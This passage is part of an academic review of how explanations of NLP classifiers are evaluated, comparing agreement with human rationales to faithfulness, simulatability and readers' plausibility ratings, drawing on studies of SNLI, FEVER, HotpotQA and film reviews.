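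FEVER's rationales lose almost nothing by this measure, but they consist of whole evidence sentences together with the claim, so the result is weak evidence about rationales of only a few highlighted words. The loss is larger on e-SNLI, perhaps because too few words are marked, or because the model handles fragments poorly, having never seen them in training.

To separate them, Carton and colleagues trained another model on both full texts and rationales. Its accuracy on e-SNLI's rationales was close to 100%, higher than one would expect from the meaning of the words. The annotation rules probably revealed the label, since a rationale with no premise words is a strong sign of "neutral". The first model's results therefore probably understate how informative the rationales are, and the second model's results overstate it.

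The same study found that, for a model trained only on full texts, replacing words with mask tokens reduced accuracy more than deleting them. Sun and colleagues used mask tokens, so some of the label changes they counted may be due to the masking itself. Carton and colleagues also found, on a reading-comprehension dataset, that dropping relevant words from a rationale hurt accuracy much more than adding irrelevant ones. Token F1 penalises both errors equally, so two explanations with the same agreement score can differ in how well they support a prediction.

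### Predicting the model's label with a second model

Simulatability is how much an explanation of a model's output helps a person or another model predict that output. Sun and colleagues measured it automatically. For each extraction method, they trained a second model, with the same architecture as the first, to reproduce the first model's labels from the text and its explanation. A control model received only the text. The gain from the explanation is the second model's F1 score minus the control model's.

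They added the explanations to the text in two ways. Symbol insertion puts angle brackets around the highlighted words and marks their rank, which paired words share. Text insertion lists the highlighted words after the original text. They highlighted as many tokens as there were in the top span pair. The table gives the gain in F1 points, averaged over Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. The averages and the counts below are calculated from the published results.

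| Model and dataset | Insertion | Span pairs | Token pairs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Symbols | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| | Text | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| BERT, FEVER | Symbols | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| | Text | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| BART, SNLI | Symbols | 7.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| | Text | 5.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| BART, FEVER | Symbols | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| | Text | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Span pairs have the highest average gain in every row. Sun and colleagues report that span pairs lead in 9 of the 12 individual comparisons with symbol insertion, but their tables show 10. The missing case is probably BART on FEVER with Shapley values, where single tokens' gain of 6.7 is in bold although span pairs gained 7.2.

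With text insertion, span pairs lead in only 8 of 12 comparisons, including all six with BART but only two of six with BERT, so the ranking depends partly on the format. Symbols gave larger gains than text for BART in 17 of 18 comparisons. Text gave larger gains for BERT in only 11 of 18, although Sun and colleagues write that it consistently worked better.

Some of the gains may also come from information that a reader wouldn't count as explanation. The second model sees highlights during testing as well as training, and the first model's prediction influenced which words were highlighted. The choice of words can leak the label, as e-SNLI's neutral rationales show. Sun and colleagues argue that highlights can't leak it because they contain nothing beyond the input, but this is true only of the words themselves. The study has no control model trained with randomly chosen highlights. Such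 a control would not rule out this kind of leakage, but it would show how much of the gain comes from the added marks.

Better agreement did not reliably bring larger gains. The largest F1 gain with either format, 8.3 points, came from single tokens chosen by Shapley values for BART on SNLI, although those tokens agreed with annotators less than random tokens did. Tokens chosen by attention weights agreed better but raised F1 by only 1.5 points. Among single-token explanations, the technique that agreed best with annotators gave the smallest gain in three of the four combinations of model and dataset with symbol insertion, and in two of the four with text insertion. Three techniques are too few to establish a negative relation, but these results do not support using agreement as a substitute for simulatability.

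### When low agreement is the right result

The strongest objection to rewarding agreement is that it can favor human-looking explanations that hide a model's use of shortcuts. If a model relies on an accidental pattern in the data, a faithful explanation shows that pattern, but people who justify the correct label have no reason to mark it. A faithful explanation should therefore have low agreement with the human rationales in such cases.

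This is a practical concern on SNLI, where a model can get two-thirds of the labels right without seeing the premise. Suppose the premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis is "Two women are sleeping", and a model predicts contradiction only because "sleeping" is common in contradictory hypotheses. An annotator marks "running" and "sleeping". A faithful highlight contains only "sleeping" and has a token F1 of 0.67, while an unfaithful one that adds "running" scores 1. Choosing by agreement would favor the unfaithful highlight, which wrongly suggests that the model compared the two sentences.

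Agreement also detects this shortcut poorly, because annotators mark the word the shortcut relies on anyway. An F1 of 0.67 would look respectable beside most published scores. In pair explanations, every pair includes a premise word, so a ranked list of pairs can't show that the model ignored the premise, although very low scores for all the pairs might suggest it.

Defenders of agreement can reply that it still helps to assess the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) describes human rationales as a tool for checking whether models learn labels for the right reasons or rely on shortcuts in a dataset. On this view, low agreement is useful information about the model rather than a defect of the explanation.

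This reply requires independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. Without it, low agreement could mean that the model used a shortcut or that the explanation method picked the wrong words, and high agreement could come from a method that favours words people find important whatever the model does. Sun and colleagues argue that explanations that fail tests of faithfulness should not be considered further, because they can hide a model's flaws and biases. Sun's thesis adds that removal tests may take away useful context or detect only one kind of dependence, and recommends evaluating faithfulness and plausibility separately.

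The reply also depends on the human reference, because if annotators marked only one of several good reasons, a model that used another would seem to be using a shortcut. The model must also have predicted the label that the annotators justified, or the two explanations concern different answers. And the explanation must show whether the model used a relation or only one word of it, which a list of single tokens often can't do.

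Testing human rationales directly on the model avoids the first of these problems because it doesn't require an extraction method. Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that two models depended unusually little on the relevant links in FEVER claims labelled "refutes" or "not enough information". The same two models had low F1 scores on the annotated examples, which fits the idea that they had failed to learn the relations people use. But because these models made so many wrong predictions, the human links often justified a label the model hadn't chosen. Repeating the test on only the examples each model labelled correctly would show whether it was right for reasons that people would recognise.

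## Whether agreement shows that people find an explanation plausible

Researchers often take a high agreement score to mean that people will find an explanation plausible. In the running example, "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking", and an annotator might mark "women" and "men". If a method highlights the same two words, a researcher may conclude that people will find the explanation plausible, even though no reader has seen it.

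When researchers compare methods, they usually call the lower-scoring method's explanations less plausible. This assumes that readers are less convinced by highlights that differ from the reference, which is a weaker inference than the one from high agreement to plausibility. For example, "running" and "walking" score zero against this annotator, but a reader would have little reason to object to highlighting them.

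### The case for the inference

The most explicit defence of using agreement to measure plausibility comes from Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to rely more on the words that annotators had marked, then measured plausibility by overlap with those words. They considered a user study redundant because, in their view, participants would only compare the machine's highlights with their own idea of the right ones, and the annotators had already recorded such ideas.

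This argument works best when nearly everyone would mark the same words, such as "great movie" in a favourable film review. It is weaker when several reasons could support a label, as with many SNLI labels. A participant may then disagree with the annotator about which words to highlight, and may also accept more than one set of highlights.

Carton and colleagues describe another reason for trusting human rationales: people usually supply the labels in language datasets, so it seems natural to treat their reasons as authoritative too. But a different label is an error because the human labels define the task, and this does not make a different highlight an error.

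Some researchers include agreement in the definition of plausibility. Muscato and colleagues define plausibility as how well a model's rationales align with human annotations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes a match with the rationale people would expect in its definition. The definition also covers expectations about the method's behaviour, for instance that different inputs should get different explanations. If plausibility means agreement, a high agreement score establishes plausibility by definition, but gives no information about whether readers would be convinced.

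Other papers define plausibility by people's reactions but measure it by overlap. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) defines plausibility as the user's assessment of how well an explanation agrees with prior knowledge. It then recommends comparing heatmaps with regions that people have marked, for example by intersection over union. This assumes that the marked regions reflect how users would judge the heatmap if they saw it.

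Later work can also cite an agreement score as if it showed what people find plausible. Sun, Warren and colleagues write that previous work has shown extracted span pairs to be plausible to humans. One of the two papers they cite is Sun and colleagues' comparison of tokens, token pairs and span pairs, which measured overlap with existing annotations, not readers' judgments. Sun's thesis describes plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable to people, and treats agreement only as a proxy for it.

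### How judging an explanation differs from writing one

People can accept a reason that they would not have thought of themselves, or that the annotation instructions would have ruled out. Annotators follow instructions to find words in a text that justify a given label, while readers judge whether words already marked by a person or a machine make sense. For example, e-SNLI's workers could not mark the premise of a neutral pair, but a reader who doesn't know this rule has no reason to object to a highlighted premise word.

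Readers may also see a different label from the one the annotator justified. If the model wrongly predicts entailment in the running example, highlighting "women" and "men" would puzzle them, because those words count against the label. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *UNIREX* that people would ideally judge a model's explanations repeatedly during training, as its predictions change, but that this costs too much.

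Presentation also matters to readers, but token-level agreement doesn't measure it. Lines drawn from "women" to "walking" and from "running" to "men" would look wrong to a reader but wouldn't lower the token-level score. Interaction-level agreement detects this error, but with exact matching it also gives no credit for linking "women" with "Two men", though few readers would consider that link a mistake.

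### Readers prefer unbroken passages, even random ones

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tested whether people prefer unbroken passages to scattered words. Their system, FRESH, selects part of a text and passes only that part to a classifier. In the user study, three crowd workers saw each selection without the rest of the text, guessed the label, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the ease of reading from 1 to 5.

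Jain and colleagues compared human rationales with random text and with text selected by FRESH and by an earlier system from Lei and colleagues. They used 100 examples from each of two datasets. One contains film reviews, and in the other, MultiRC, the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true.

| Source | Form | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: ease of reading | MultiRC: correct guesses | MultiRC: ease of reading |
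|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | As marked | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| Random | Passage | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| | Scattered words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues | Passage | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| | Scattered words | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| FRESH | Passage | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| | Scattered words | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

Readers can rate two kinds of random selection quite differently even when their token-level agreement is about the same. A random passage and the same number of randomly scattered words should overlap with a human rationale about equally on average, because nearly every word is equally likely to be selected either way. Readers rated the passages higher than the scattered words, by 1.7 points on the reviews and 1.1 points on MultiRC. On the reviews, they found random passages as easy to read as human rationales.

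Ease of reading is only one part of plausibility, and a readable selection can be less informative. On MultiRC, the passages chosen by Lei and colleagues' system were much easier to read than the scattered words it chose. Participants were also more confident with the passages (2.90 against 2.45), but they guessed the label correctly less often.

Scattered words are probably less of a problem on SNLI, where a reader normally sees the highlights inside two short, complete sentences. The study is still relevant to Sun and colleagues' view that span pairs agree better with people because phrases are more coherent. Readers may well prefer phrases to single words, but Jain and colleagues' results suggest they would also prefer random phrases to random words, so such a preference would not show that a method had found the right phrases.

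### Close agreement and low ratings

Chan and colleagues trained models to produce highlights that were both faithful and similar to human rationales. They considered overlap a noisy measure of plausibility, so they also had five annotators judge highlights for 50 sentences from SST, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Every method highlighted as many tokens as the human rationale.

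In one task, participants saw the sentence and the highlights and guessed which label the model had predicted. In the other, they also saw the predicted label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it. The table includes two versions of UNIREX, one that trains a separate network to choose the highlights and one that uses integrated gradients. SGT+P and A2R+P are earlier methods that Chan and colleagues also trained on human rationales.

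| Highlights | Correct guesses | Confidence (1–4) | Fit with the label (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| Human rationale | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate network | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

A2R+P agreed closely with human rationales but had the lowest rating and the fewest correct guesses, at 41.2%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to its classifier, which often predicted the wrong label while the highlights, resembling the human rationale, pointed to the correct one. They call it a great example of how automatic evaluation can mislead. If participants could infer the true sentiment from A2R+P's highlights as reliably as from the human ones, a rough calculation from the 41.2% figure implies that the model mislabelled nearly two-thirds of the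 sentences.

The result is therefore strong evidence that agreement can fail to indicate plausibility when the labels don't match, but it is no evidence that readers would dislike the same highlights beside the correct label.

The two versions of UNIREX better fit the usual inference that closer agreement means a more plausible explanation. On SST as a whole, the version with a separate network had an area under the precision-recall curve of 85.8. The integrated-gradients version scored 47.6 or 54.8, depending on how it reduced the gradients to one score per token, and random scores reached 44.9. People also rated the separate network's highlights higher, at 3.96 against 3.26 for the integrated-gradients version. But they rated the human rationales, which match the reference perfectly by definition, only 0.04 points above the separate network's highlights. Large differences in agreement may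 therefore predict ratings when the labels are mostly right, but small differences between high agreement scores may not matter to readers.

The study also raises doubts about the human rationales. Participants guessed the label correctly 92.0% of the time without highlights but only 81.2% with the human ones. Chan and colleagues say the second figure reflects the difference between the true label and the label a model predicts, but that can't explain the drop, because the true label counted as the correct answer in both conditions. When the highlights looked odd, participants may have thought the model had made a mistake.

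Participants often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for the ratings of fit. With five people and 50 sentences, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

### Better decisions with a lower F1

In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) studied whether explanations help people judge a model's answers. They used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from two Wikipedia articles. Its reference explanations are sets of sentences, as in the original FEVER annotation.

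Schuff and colleagues give two reasons to expect F1 to be misleading. First, an explanation that includes one of two reference sentences but omits the one containing the answer gets partial credit, although the user cannot check the answer with it. Second, when the model answers wrongly, an explanation that shows exactly where the wrong answer came from can have an F1 of zero, although it would help the user spot the mistake.

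In the study, 40 participants each judged 25 answers. Each participant saw answers and explanations from one of three models, or the reference answers and explanations. The first model was an existing system, and the second produced its answer using only the sentences it had selected. The third was trained with an extra penalty that tied explanations more closely to answers. The table compares the models' explanations with the reference explanations and gives the change in the share of answers that participants judged correctly.

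| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Participants' correct judgements, compared with the existing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 78.0 | 85.3 | 79.3 | – |
| Answers only from selected sentences | 78.8 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 9.2% higher |
| Extra training penalty | 66.8 | 93.3 | 75.6 | 10.8% higher |

Participants made the best judgements with the model whose explanations had the lowest F1. That model also had the highest recall, which makes sense if a missing sentence harms users more than an extra one. When Schuff and colleagues ranked the models by combined F1 for answers and explanations, as HotpotQA's leaderboard does, the order was the exact reverse of the ranking by participants' judgements.

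They also proposed a score that needs no human reference:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

Here c_rel(k) is the share of answers that change when up to k sentences are removed from the explanation, and c_irr(k) is the share that change when up to k other sentences are removed. For all three models, a higher FARM score at k = 4 went with participants accepting fewer wrong answers. FARM resembles comprehensiveness, so this result hints that a test of faithfulness might predict some benefits to users better than agreement does.

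Three models are too few to establish this. Two unrelated rankings of three items have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exact opposites, and Schuff and colleagues compared many pairs of rankings. The models also differed in accuracy, which affects how easy their answers are to judge. Finally, the comparison concerns how well and how quickly people decided, and a person can find an explanation convincing and still decide badly.

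### Ratings of explanations in fact-checking

More recent evidence comes from fact-checking, the task in FEVER, although the explanations are written text instead of highlights. Sun, Warren and colleagues built CLUE, a system that extracts span pairs from a language model and has the model explain in words why it is uncertain about a claim. In one version, the prompt lists the three most important span pairs. The other version also adjusts the model's attention to focus on those spans during writing.

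The adjusted version followed the spans more closely. With the Qwen model on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, its explanations mentioned 44% of the supplied span pairs, compared with 33% for the prompt-only version. It also scored higher on faithfulness, measured by whether explanations mention the words that most affect the model's uncertainty. But readers ranked the prompt-only version slightly higher for overall quality.

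Sun, Warren and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some extracted spans are fragments, and following them closely can make the writing less natural. The looser version may also include points that readers consider important but the extraction missed. Both reasons fit the idea that a method's spans can be informative about the model without being what readers want to see. But the study did not compare the spans with human rationales, so it can't show whether closer agreement would have improved the rankings.

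The rankings themselves are weak evidence. Twelve participants compared three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from each of the two versions of CLUE and one from a plain prompt without extracted spans, and agreement among participants was moderate to low. CLUE's explanations came first for overall quality 67.8% of the time, against 32.5% for the plain prompt. The CLUE figure appears to combine its two versions, one of which would come first two-thirds of the time if participants chose at random. If so, participants showed almost no preference on overall quality. On helpfulness, CLUE came first 73.0% of the time, about six percentage points above chance.

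*Show Me the Evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports another user study of AI-supported fact-checking. According to Sun, Warren and colleagues, participants found explanations of the model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict and a numerical uncertainty score alone. This supports giving people some explanation, but it does not show whether they would prefer one that highlights the same phrases an annotator chose.

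For written explanations, researchers have compared automatic scores directly with people's ratings. *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning* (2022) studies models that answer a question about an image and explain the answer. It uses human ratings because, according to earlier work it cites, every automatic measure of explanation quality correlated only weakly with people's ratings of plausibility. One of its tasks is a version of SNLI in which an image replaces the premise. A written explanation can overlap little with a reference because the same reason can be worded in many ways. The correlation might therefore be stronger for highlights, although annotators' highlights vary too.

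### Whether plausibility is a good goal

Even a perfect measure of plausibility might give high scores to the wrong explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame, or persuading others that a decision was right. Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's decision wants to understand how the model reached it, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. Designing a system to give plausible explanations therefore serves a different aim from the user's. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

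*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects to scoring explanations by their agreement with human annotations, because the annotations record knowledge that is independent of the model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) examines plausibility as a standard for explainable AI and notes that researchers usually measure it by where the highlighted features are or how importance scores correlate.

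Resck and colleagues reply to Jacovi and Goldberg that their own method changes the classifier rather than teaching an explanation technique to persuade people. They train the classifier partly on the marked words alone, so it should rely on those words, and a faithful explanation should then show them. They also cite Zhou and colleagues' view that, of two equally correct explanations, the one closer to human rationales may be preferable because it is easier to understand.

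This is a reasonable defence if the classifier changes in the intended way. Resck and colleagues support it with tests of faithfulness on nine combinations of model and dataset. Sufficiency improved in seven, but comprehensiveness fell slightly in six. The gain in sufficiency may partly come from the similarity between training and test, since a model trained on the marked words alone should do better when tested on only a few highlighted words.

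The benefit to readers is also uncertain. Agreement rose by 0.4 to 7.0 points, and by less than 2.5 points in eight of the nine cases. No reader compared the explanations from before and after training, though Resck and colleagues call the improvement in explanation quality significant. For one hate speech detection model, agreement rose by only 1.1 points, and about half of the explanations had already matched the human rationale perfectly.

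### How to test the inference directly

None of the user studies described here asked people to judge span pairs on SNLI or FEVER. The film-review and question-answering studies used different tasks, and CLUE's participants saw written text. A direct test would score explanations against SpanEx and ask people to rate the same explanations.

Each participant would see the two texts, the model's predicted label and one explanation, and would rate how convincing the explanation is. The page should not show the human rationale, because participants might then rate how well the explanation matches it. People who annotated SpanEx should not take part, because they might favour the kind of links they had learned to make.

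Explanations taken only from existing methods would differ in several ways at once. Researchers could add constructed explanations to separate the possible causes of a high or low rating, as in this version of the running example:

| Explanation | Label shown | What the ratings would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "women" with "men"; "running" with "walking" | Contradiction | How people rate a full match with the low-level reference |
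| "women" with "walking"; "running" with "men" | Contradiction | Whether wrong links matter when the words are right |
| "Two women" with "Two men"; "are running" with "are walking" | Contradiction | Whether people prefer whole phrases |
| "running" with "walking" | Contradiction | Whether one complete reason is enough |
| "women" with "men"; "running" with "walking" | Entailment | Whether a match with the reference convinces people when the model is wrong |

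A test with longer examples would also have to include random phrases, to check whether people rate any well-formed phrase highly. Links made by another annotator would provide a human standard for comparison. If readers rated those links no higher than machine explanations that agree poorly with the reference, the reference would be a poor guide to what convinces people.

The analysis should compare explanations of the same example. Short sentence pairs tend to have high agreement by chance and are probably easier to understand. Agreement and plausibility ratings could therefore rise together across examples even if agreement never predicted which of two explanations for the same pair people would rate higher.

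Researchers would also need enough ratings for each explanation, since individual ratings vary so much. If r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same explanations, the reliability of an average over n people is

R = n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

and no score can be expected to correlate with that average by more than the square root of R. Suppose r is 0.16, the kappa that Chan and colleagues found for ratings of fit. With five raters, R is 0.49 and the highest expected correlation is 0.70. With 20 raters, R is 0.79 and the limit rises to 0.89. The true r is probably higher than that kappa, which counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, but a small study could still make a good measure look poor.

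The data would also show how large a difference in agreement has to be before it affects readers' ratings. If a gain of ten points in interaction-level agreement reliably raised ratings of the same example, but one or two points did not, researchers could use agreement to reject clearly worse methods. They would still need to ask readers for ratings when two methods scored about the same.
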